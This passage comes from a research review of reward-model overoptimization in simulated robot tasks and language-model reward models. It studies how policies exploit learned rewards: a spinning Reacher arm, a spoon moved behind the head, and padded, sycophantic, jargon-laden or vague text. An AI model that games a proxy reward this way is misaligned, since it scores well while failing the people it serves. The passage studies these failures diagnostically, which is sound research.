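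This favours the causal explanation. Robometer rewarded opening a drawer, which usually accompanies success, even when it was the wrong drawer. The failure did not depend on extreme values, because the base policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one in seven attempts. The evidence comes from only two robot tasks, but it identifies the faulty feature, which none of the average curves in this section do.

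### Curves judged by people

Apart from the simulator and the legal answer key, these experiments used other models as the gold measure, and those models may share the proxy's faults. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by contrast, Stiennon and colleagues had people judge the summaries throughout the rise and fall. Runaway length is unlikely to explain the fall, because the task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens.

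Length did matter during the rise. Among the policies people liked, differences in length explained about a third of the largest model's advantage over ordinary supervised training. After a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. This correction can't show whether length itself helped or merely accompanied better coverage of the post.

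Later human ratings mostly cover single points or very light optimization. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), human judges compared the outputs of seven models and largely agreed with a language-model judge, except that they gave lower ratings to the wordy answers of a policy trained against a general reward model. The GPT-4 win rates in the DPO experiments may similarly understate the harm done by length.

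Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, produced newer curves from human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They gave more weight to the existing items that a proxy scored highly, without generating new text, and calculated how the average human rating changed. On summaries, the rating rose by about 0.21 points, and their forecasts missed by 0.017 on average. But these tests went only as far as 0.10 nats, about half the distance of best-of-2, so the curves can't show whether human ratings would eventually fall.

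### What a good fit can establish

Choi and colleagues also proved a result about the shape of such curves. Under mild conditions, the gain from a small amount of ideal KL-penalized optimization is approximately

A·d + B·d².

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with A as α and B as −β. Let Z be the proxy reward in standard deviations from its mean, and J the gold reward measured from its mean. Then

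A = √2 · E[JZ], and B = E[JZ²] − (2/3) · E[JZ] · E[Z³],

where E is the average over the base policy's responses. A depends on how closely gold reward follows the proxy, and B mostly on whether responses with unusual proxy scores are better or worse than average.

In Models 2 and 3 from earlier, where length either helps up to a point or doesn't help, A is √2 and B is −0.4. Both coefficients come from the joint distribution of proxy and gold reward, which contains no information about what would happen if someone changed a feature. Any proxy that meets the conditions follows this formula for a short distance, so a good fit over that distance is not evidence for a particular mechanism.

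A fit over a longer distance is more useful because it can help a developer forecast the peak. But even the curvature, B, can be hard to measure. When Choi and colleagues estimated it from 30% of each data set, 25% to 53% of their uncertainty intervals included zero.

The horizontal axis can be unreliable too. For *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the researchers had to match 752 gold ratings to exported KL values that had no checkpoint labels. They couldn't fully reconstruct how those values had been processed, and present the plots only as descriptive.

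Real training also departs from ideal reweighting. Choi and colleagues trained a model with DPO and measured the gain with a separate gold reward model. The gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL divergence, roughly 0.021 instead of 0.042. A coefficient fitted to a training run therefore reflects the optimizer's inefficiency as well as the proxy's faults.

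## Simulated robot tasks where the true reward is known

In a simulated robot task, the true reward is a formula, so we can check which features affect it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used such tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* to study why policies fail when they optimize a learned reward. In one task, the reward model relied on a feature that had no effect on the true reward. In another, it extended a real relation beyond the range where it held. Removing the irrelevant features helped in the first task but not in the second.

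### Accurate reward models and failed policies

The study, a 2023 conference paper, focuses on three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot must scratch a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded its attempts with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. They paired each of 324 attempts with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. The labels contained no mistakes, and the reward model's inputs included everything the true reward depended on.

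They trained a small neural network on these comparisons, then trained a policy for a million steps using the network's scores as the reward. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| True reward after training on the learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
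| True reward after training on the true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success rate after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

Weak optimization can't explain these failures, because the reward model scored the failing policy above the good one in all three tasks. In Reacher, for example, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4.

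These results describe policies at the end of training, so they don't show whether true reward rose before it fell. But they allow a closer look at what the reward model got wrong.

### Reacher: a feature that never mattered

At each step, Reacher's true reward is

−(distance from tip to target) − (size of the torques)².

The reward model received 13 numbers. The true reward depends on five of them, which give the position of the tip relative to the target and the two torques. The other eight are the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Tien and colleagues call these distractors because they have no effect of their own on the true reward.

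The trained policy folded the arm and spun it. To find out why, the researchers measured how small changes in each input affected the learned score. The score rose a little with joint speed, which had a slight positive correlation with true reward in the training data. Spinning the arm raised joint speed far beyond anything in those data.

A small error in the score can have this effect. Suppose the learned score is −distance + 0.01 × speed. If distances in the training data range from 0 to 0.4 and speeds from 0 to 5, speed changes the score by at most 0.05, and the model ranks most attempts correctly. At a speed of 100, speed adds 1 to the score, which is more than the arm could gain by reaching the target.

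The policy loses true reward because a folded, spinning arm doesn't hold its tip on the target, not because speed lowers that reward directly. Similarly, legal jargon crowded out the answers in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment.

When Tien and colleagues removed all eight distractors from the reward model's input, the policy's true reward improved drastically. True reward fell almost linearly with the number of distractors they left in. This is strong evidence that the distractors caused much of the failure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because they removed the joint angles and target coordinates too.

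The original model had also misjudged features that do matter. It rewarded a larger gap between tip and target along one axis, and it rewarded one of the torques. Without the distractors, it mostly penalized that torque, as it should.

### Feeding: a real relation extended too far

In Feeding, the true reward depends partly on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between their positions, which is negative when the spoon is in front of the face and positive when it is behind. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, so a rising signed difference meant it was getting closer.

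Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, with x = 0 at the mouth. The distance part of the true reward is −|x|, and the learned version is x. Moving the spoon from x = −30 to x = −10 raises both by 20. But at x = 20, behind the head, the true value is −20 and the learned value is +20. The policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

Tien and colleagues also describe this as a spurious correlation, since signed difference and distance are correlated in the training data. But bringing the spoon closer from the front raises the true reward, so the failure is extremal by the dose-response test. It is a regime change, because the slope reverses at the mouth. In Reacher, by contrast, changing the speed with position and torques fixed would not affect the true reward at any speed.

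Removing the distractors didn't help in Feeding. The researchers attribute this to the spoon's position relative to the mouth, a misleading input that stayed in because it is a causal feature.

The effect of more data also differed between the two tasks. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%. In Reacher, the success rate was 4%, 5% and 10%, and the true reward was worst with the most data. Feeding may have improved more because its larger data sets contained more of the rare attempts that passed the mouth. The comparison is weak, though, because each result comes from only three training runs.

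The Feeding ablation is also weaker evidence than the Reacher ablation. In another comparison in the same paper, a Feeding reward model whose inputs included every causal feature produced a policy with a true reward of 126 and a 97% success rate. So the mistake doesn't ruin every version of the task, and where it is absent, removing distractors can't improve the policy much.

### One failure with two parts

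The Reacher failure was both causal and extremal. It was causal because the reward model gave weight to speed, an irrelevant feature, and without that weight spinning would not have raised the modeled reward. It was extremal because the policy pushed speed far outside its usual range, and at ordinary speeds the weight would have done little harm.

In the numerical example above, limiting speed to 5 would keep the policy from giving up more than 0.05 of distance for the speed bonus, and removing speed from the score would eliminate the problem. In Feeding, keeping the spoon in front of the face would be enough to prevent the problem, while removing the spoon's position relative to the mouth would discard information the task needs. Both tasks show high scores with low true reward, but the ablation can distinguish a feature that should never have counted from one that should count only within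 a certain range.

Each part can also occur without the other. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a small grid world with two rooms, in which the agent should stay in the inner one. The reward model received only a label for the agent's current cell, so it had no other feature to use in place of the goal. The training data rarely covered the outer room, and some reward models gave cells there falsely high scores. Many new policies trained on those scores earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the policy that had collected the training data.

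Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, produced the opposite case. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube was always the same colour in training. The researchers then swapped the colours but not the sizes. On a picking task, the reward model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54%, close to chance. When the model worked from images, its accuracy on a pulling task fell from 100% to 5%, so it almost always chose by colour. Both colours had appeared in training, and neither was an extreme value.

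Adding more of those comparisons could not have separated colour from size. Hwang and colleagues instead attached a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the model to base its preference on the part of its internal representation that matched the reason. In a version with two tasks, accuracy on picking after the swap rose to 82%. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) get similar information without words. A person moves an object in the scene while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction.

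### Distance from the true reward, on and off the training data

Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true one directly. They used a measure called EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations. As *STARC* (2023) sets out, the distance is

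√((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The researchers trained two reward models for the Feeding task, one on perfect labels and the other on labels from a simulated person who sometimes chose the worse attempt. They measured each model's distance from the true reward in the situations in the training data and in those the optimized policy visited.

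| Labels | Distance on training data | Distance on situations visited during optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The model with noisy labels looks closer to the true reward on the training data, but it is farther away in the situations the optimizer reached. Someone choosing between the two models on training data alone would pick the worse one.

The reversal is small, however, with all four distances corresponding to correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. A comparison of reward-model sizes shows a larger effect. The bigger network's correlation with the true reward was 0.91 on the training data and about 0 on the situations visited during optimization. The smaller network's correlations were 0.89 and 0.28.

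Tien and colleagues' results show that EPIC isn't always robust to the choice of situations, although *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* had found that it was. They also show that much of a reward model's error can go undetected until a policy optimizes against the model. But a small weight on speed and a signed distance would both go unnoticed on the training data, so a large gap between the two EPIC distances doesn't favour either the extremal or the causal explanation.

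Some faults can be detected before optimization. When the researchers hid all information about the food from a Feeding reward model, its distance from the true reward on the training data was 0.684, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.06. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden succeeded in 99%.

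### Keeping the policy near the training data

Tien and colleagues tested whether penalizing a policy for leaving the training data improves its performance, as it should if leaving the data is why the policy fails. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell situations in the training data from those an optimized policy visited. They used its output to estimate the KL divergence between the two and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped, and performance got worse.

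They had trained the discriminator in advance and kept it fixed, so the policy could exploit the discriminator's errors as well as the reward model's. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later got this kind of penalty to work by retraining the discriminator alongside the policy. In one of their tasks, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy overweights the cost of insulin. The table gives the true reward in thousands.

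| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Optimized on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Penalty on unusual actions | −74.8 |
| Penalty on unusual situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Optimized on the true reward | −43.4 |

The failed penalty therefore isn't good evidence against an extremal failure. Laidlaw and colleagues' success isn't evidence for one either, since staying near familiar situations would also have stopped the Reacher arm from spinning at high speed. The two studies also differ in that Laidlaw and colleagues kept the policy close to a sensible base policy, while the training data in the earlier study included completely random behaviour.

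Tien and colleagues also tried adding new comparisons by repeatedly taking ten attempts from the latest policy, labelling them against one another and the older data, and updating both the reward model and the policy. Performance was still poor after 50 rounds. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) had more success in other control tasks by starting from a hand-written reward and learning a correction to it. They compared the optimized policy with a reference policy, and their training favoured lowering scores that were too high over raising others. New comparisons can thus repair a reward, depending on how the reward model learns from them.

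### When identical training gives different goals

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) followed up with six small grid tasks. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a sign of success. But the water settles wherever the agent stops, so a reward model that relies on it will reward standing still anywhere.

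The most important factor was how often a training run learned the wrong goal. In a task with lava to avoid, the standard method had an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs learned the real goal and others learned the misleading one. A curve averaged over such runs could show a moderate loss of true reward even if few individual runs had a loss of that size.

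Chen and colleagues' method chooses the most informative attempts, ranks them from best to worst, and infers further comparisons from the ranking. In a larger test, their method failed in 2 of 25 runs and the standard method in 6 of 25, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

More comparisons also helped the standard method, which became as consistent with 1,500 comparisons as the new method was with 300 queries. Unlike colour and size in the cube tasks, still water and success didn't always coincide, so more data could gradually separate them.

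### How far this applies to language models

These experiments show that a reward model can be very accurate on new comparisons and still fail under optimization for either reason. They can't show how often each reason applies to language models, and the two settings differ in several ways that matter.

The reward model in Reacher had 13 separate inputs, and the researchers knew which eight to delete. A reward model for text takes text as input, so length is not a separate input that can be deleted. Even when the inputs are separate, someone has to decide which are irrelevant. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used a language model to decide this in a task where a robot arm hands over a coffee mug. Deleting the inputs that the language model marked as irrelevant worked poorly, probably because some of them mattered. Training the reward model to be less sensitive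 to those inputs worked better, since the reward model could still use them.

Robots also act over many steps. In the insulin task, a slightly lower dose at each step eventually takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, although no single dose looks unusual. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this problem doesn't arise in the same form for a language model answering a single prompt, but may for one that holds long conversations or uses tools. The Reacher result therefore applies more naturally to long reinforcement-learning runs and agents than to best-of-n, which only selects from sampled responses.

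The complexity of the true reward also matters. Tien and colleagues found an exception to their results in HalfCheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. That speed was one of the reward model's inputs, and with 7,140 or more comparisons the model's scores roughly agreed with the true reward.

The quality of a text is probably more like Itch Scratching. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the information needed to detect this, but the policy still didn't scratch when the researchers added data, enlarged the network or removed distractors. Performance improved drastically only when they added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. Here the reward model failed mainly because it couldn't learn how several relevant features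 worked together, and neither the extremal nor the causal explanation describes that failure well.

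## Editing one feature of a text at a time

Researchers can't delete length from a reward model's input the way Tien and colleagues deleted joint speed, so they edit the text and compare the scores of two versions that differ in one feature. The comparison shows whether that feature raises the score, but not whether the rise is a mistake, because readers may value the feature too.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

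The simplest way to check a reward model for length bias is to compare the average scores of long and short answers in a data set:

E[R | long] − E[R | short].

Long answers may also be better informed or more neatly formatted, and this difference includes the effect of everything that comes with length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, instead estimate the average treatment effect, a standard quantity in causal inference:

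ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))].

Here Y(1) is a response with the feature and Y(0) is an otherwise identical response without it. The data contain only one of the two, so the researchers had GPT-4o write the other. For length, they told it to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else.

GPT-4o changed other things anyway. It nearly always corrected typos, for example, whichever feature it was editing. Suppose the score is the sum of a part f that depends on length and a part e that depends on things the rewriter may alter, such as spelling. Subtracting the score of a shortened answer from the score of the long original gives

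f(long) − f(short) + e(original) − e(rewritten).

The last two terms are bias. If the rewriter also tidies the text, comparing a long original with its shortened version understates the benefit of length, and comparing a short original with its lengthened version overstates it. These errors cancel only if long and short originals are equally common and equally untidy.

RATE removes the bias by rewriting twice. GPT-4o shortens the long original, then lengthens the shortened version. The reward model scores these two texts, and the original drops out of the comparison:

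R(lengthened again) − R(shortened).

Both texts now have the rewriter's spelling and formatting, so the e terms cancel on average. Short originals go through the same steps in the opposite order.

One of the test answers, about the history of first-person shooter games, began without capital letters and scored 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and the version shortened again scored 0.147. The estimated effect of the extra length is 0.038 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.007 when it is compared with the second rewrite. Across the eight randomly chosen answers that the paper prints from this test, the average effect drops from 0.019 with one rewrite to 0.002 with two, though eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

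Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same pattern in both directions. For example, it must fix typos as often when it lengthens a response as when it shortens one. Second, these changes must add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the feature. A reward model that penalized typos more heavily in long answers would violate the second assumption.

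To test RATE against a known answer, the researchers added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review shouldn't affect its score. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly attribute a 2-point loss to the vowel, while RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly finds no effect. As the researchers misspelled more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages moved farther from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to it.

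### How much of length bias is about length

On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. NCSOFT built one of these models to correct another model's biases, including length. Based on RATE's estimates, the new model improved less on length than the simple comparison indicated, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

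This weakens the usual account of long answers, in which both explanations assume that the reward model rewards length. If the score mostly depends on features that tend to accompany length, a policy gains little by padding its answers. But a small effect can still matter under optimization, as joint speed did in Reacher. RATE also treats length as binary, so it can't show what happens when an answer becomes five times as long.

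The assumption about direction is also less plausible for length, because a rewriter that lengthens an answer tends to add material. A sample pair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sentence on how exercise helps the heart, the muscles and stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. Some readers would find these details useful, so the edit changed the answer's usefulness as well as its length.

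### Asking people about the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double-rewrite method to make pairs for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had three people judge each of 100 pairs and took the majority's preferred version. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, since these concerned language-processing research, and recruited online workers for the rest.

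Four reward models scored the same pairs. They disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, averaged over the five features. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

The averages hide large differences between features. The reward models responded most strongly to structure, scoring the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs. People chose that version about as often, and the reward models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of pairs. Vagueness had a weaker effect on the scores, with the vague version winning about 61% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. Structure would look like the worst fault from the scores alone, even though it was the feature on which the reward models agreed with people most.

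In the length pairs, the reward models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people favoured it 33.7% of the time. The human judgments are noisy. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs used, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs and the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. The overall gap of 26 points is therefore more reliable than the human judgment on any single pair. People also differ in how much they care about length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants who more often asked for shorter responses gave length less weight when they rated other conversations.

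Jargon comes closest to fitting the causal explanation. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models favoured it in 47.5% of pairs. Annotators seem to have liked something that accompanied jargon rather than the jargon itself. This evidence is indirect because the two sets of human choices came from different people and covered different questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that isolating a feature may make it more noticeable.

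The other features don't show this reversal. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as on the edited pairs. The training labels therefore don't obviously explain the reward models' preference for vague answers.

### The two measurements a diagnosis needs

A causal diagnosis requires measuring how an edit changes both the proxy reward and the gold reward. A change in the proxy reward alone doesn't show why optimization fails, because a good reward model should respond to any edit that improves an answer.

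| Effect of adding the feature on the proxy | Effect on gold reward | What follows, at the level tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | The reward model doesn't rely on the feature |
| Rises | Rises | The reliance is at least partly justified |
| Rises | None, or falls | The reward model relies on a feature that doesn't help |

Ordinary human ratings can't replace the measurement on gold reward. In the human comparisons that *JudgmentBench* (2026) started from, the better output was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so it was impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether judges rewarded length. The researchers generated new outputs that reversed which was longer, but warned that regenerating a text may also change its quality.

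Length may also affect gold reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a method for removing length bias but acknowledges that human preferences may depend on length, since people often favour more detailed answers.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) count a feature as a bias only if adding it raises the reward model's score on average and makes a judge less likely to choose the response. They compare two rewrites of the same original, one with the feature and one without, and use three different rewriting models so that the result doesn't depend on how one model rewrites. On questions about invented events, adding false but plausible details raised the score of Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred those versions only 15.6% of the time.

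Their judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could make its judgments unreliable for some features. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A language-model judge could therefore miss a reward model's sycophancy because it has the same bias.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a candidate bias if the reward model and a person ranked the original pair differently and edits in both directions confirm that the feature affects the model's score. But the person compared the unedited texts, which differed in many features, so this procedure doesn't isolate the feature's effect on gold reward.

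A feature can meet the definition Wang and colleagues use without fitting the causal explanation. On some political questions, Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. Triple spacing is very unlikely to have correlated with good answers in the training data. The model may score unfamiliar text unreliably, which is closer to the extremal explanation. Confirming the causal explanation also requires showing that the feature correlated with quality in the training data, as jargon apparently did.

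### Training on the edited texts

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edits to retrain the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original label. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

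| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Training clearly improved the reward models' agreement with people only on vagueness and jargon. The models already judged structure about as people did and favoured sycophantic answers less often than people. Training lowered their preference for both structure and sycophancy, and agreement on these two features may have got slightly worse.

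The design of the new pairs makes such overcorrection likely. The feature always appears in the already rejected response, which trains the reward model to penalize it. Adding the feature to a copy of the chosen response and marking the two as equal would instead train the model to ignore it. The experiment also did not include optimizing a policy against the retrained reward models, so we don't know whether gold reward would have peaked later or fallen less.

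### Why edits at one ordinary level can't rule out extremal failure

All these edits start from ordinary responses and change a feature by one step, so they can miss an extremal failure. In Model 2, where length helps and then hurts, lengthening an average answer by one standard deviation raises both the proxy and gold reward, but gold reward still falls under strong optimization.

Structure may be a real example. People liked the change from prose to a list, and the reward models correctly rewarded it. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, however, a policy trained against a rubric came to write repeated headers and placeholder lists. These are different systems, but the same preference for structure could be correct when a text has one list and harmful when it has ten.

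A researcher who checks only whether an edit raises or lowers gold reward can also miss a partly causal failure. In the mixed case where 40% of length's apparent benefit is real, the same edit raises gold reward by 0.2, so length appears to help. But naturally longer answers gain 0.8, and the difference of 0.6 is benefit that accompanies length without being caused by it. Detecting the failure therefore requires comparing the sizes of the two effects.

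*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful bias correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the test includes the true reward of every response. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the base policy. The optimized policy then improves in some cases and gets worse in others. Edits of ordinary responses are also a fixed test set, so some of the measurements have to use the responses that optimization produces.

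### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have edited a feature to several levels at several points along an overoptimization curve and measured both proxy and gold reward, though several have done part of this.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people rate responses to accounts of conflicts at work or in private life. The responses ranged from critical, through neutral and mildly supportive, to effusive flattery. Trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as the responses became more validating, as the extremal explanation would predict for a reward model that favours agreement. But Yu and Rau didn't score the responses with a reward model, and a response that disputes the user's view differs from one that praises it in more than how validating it is.

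In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the dose more precisely by adjusting a language model's internal activations to make it seek a personal relationship with the user to five different degrees. They had 2,028 people each talk to one version for four weeks. People found the moderately relationship-seeking versions the most engaging and likeable, but did not rate relationship-seeking versions as more helpful than relationship-avoiding ones.

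The diagnosis can therefore depend on the choice of gold reward. If a proxy rewarded relationship-seeking, its failure would look extremal with likeability as the gold reward. With helpfulness as the gold reward, the proxy would be relying on a feature that never improved helpfulness. The time of measurement also matters, since the advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

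*reward-lens* (2026) varies the strength of concepts such as agreement and verbosity in a reward model's activations and plots the resulting proxy score. For a Skywork model, the score rose linearly over the range tested, but the plots include no gold reward for comparison.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a policy through training. Over eight checkpoints, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and met more of the criteria that require something to be present. The researchers didn't edit the responses, and they say they did not establish causation.

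### The missing experiment

The experiment would save a policy before optimization, during the rise, near the peak and well into the fall. At each point, a rewriter would take a sample of the policy's responses and use double rewrites to raise and lower one feature to several levels. The proxy and the gold measure would then score every version.

The three models from earlier predict different changes in gold reward when an editor lengthens a policy's answers by one standard deviation. The table shows these changes for ideal KL-penalized policies. The proxy rises by 1 in every case.

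| Average length of the policy's answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Model 1: length does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2: length helps, then hurts | +0.8 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Model 3: length brings no benefit and can hurt | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.8 |

Past the peak, lengthening answers lowers gold reward in both Model 2 and Model 3, so shortening them is a better way to tell the models apart. At 8 nats, average gold reward is 0.6 in both models. If an editor cuts the answers back to the base policy's average length, gold reward in Model 2 falls to −0.2, because the edit removes everything the policy had gained. In Model 3 it rises to 3.8, because optimization has selected knowledgeable answers and the edit removes only their excess length.

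The edits would need checking for changes to other features. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used a language model to rewrite replies at seven levels of sycophancy. The replies were longest at the neutral level, at about 454 tokens, and shrank to about 370 at the sycophantic extreme. A reward model that rewarded only length would therefore appear to penalize sycophancy on this scale. A control rewrite could make the same change in length without changing sycophancy. *BiasReducer* (2026) does something similar for verbosity, subtracting the effect of a matched control rewrite from the effect of the intended one.

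The cost is modest. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, and Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their online judges a dollar per submission. At that rate, testing one feature on five policies, with four edits per policy, 100 pairs per edit and three judges per pair, would take 6,000 judgements and cost about $6,000. But 100 pairs estimate a preference rate only to within about 10 percentage points, and judges agreed so rarely about length that testing it would probably take many more pairs.

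## Looking inside the reward model

Editing a text tests a feature that a person or a language model already suspects. Researchers can also search a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score, for features nobody thought to edit. Two such studies found features that raised the scores of bad answers, and removing those features improved results. This somewhat favors the causal explanation, but activations don't measure true quality, so they can't show which explanation is right by themselves.

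### Two tools and three claims

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a feature from activations. If h is the list of activations for a response, the probe computes

w·h + b,

and researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as long and short answers. If the probe also works on new answers, the activations contain information about length.

A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. It is a small network that rewrites h as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands:

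h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a direction representing one feature, and each f is that feature's strength in the response. Training keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest, or ask a language model to do so.

Most reward models compute the score from their last activations with a single linear layer. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this to split the score in the same way:

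r ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c,

where ω is the weight that the last layer gives to a feature. Suppose a response has a "numbered steps" feature of strength 2 with weight 0.4, and an "apology" feature of strength 3 with weight 0.5. They add 0.8 and 1.5 to the score. Setting the apology feature to zero would lower the score by 1.5.

With these tools it is easy to slide from one claim about a feature to another that needs different evidence.

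| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The reward model represents apologies | A probe or an autoencoder feature detects them in new responses |
| The reward depends on apologies | The score changes when researchers remove the feature from the activations (ablation) or strengthen it (steering) |
| True quality depends on apologies | Gold reward changes when someone adds or removes apologies |

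A reward model may represent length only because the language model it was trained from did, and its reward may not depend on length at all. The reward may also depend on a feature that really improves answers. Under both the causal and extremal explanations, the reward depends on the feature, but they differ on whether answer quality also depends on it in the ordinary range.

### A probe that found complete answers

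Even the claim that a model represents a feature can be wrong, because a probe may detect something that only correlates with its label. For example, in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) hoped to find features of good reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement-learning data.

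They measured separation with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The score was 0.005 over all 16,384 features and 0.79 over only those that individually distinguished the groups. Some of that increase is circular, because they had picked the features for separating these same solutions. No feature from an autoencoder trained on ordinary text passed the same selection.

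Much of what remained had little to do with reasoning. Among high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others. Three features of a solution's form (its length, whether its answer was boxed, and whether it closed its reasoning section) were enough to rank a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier that only counted words and phrases did so 75% to 83% of the time.

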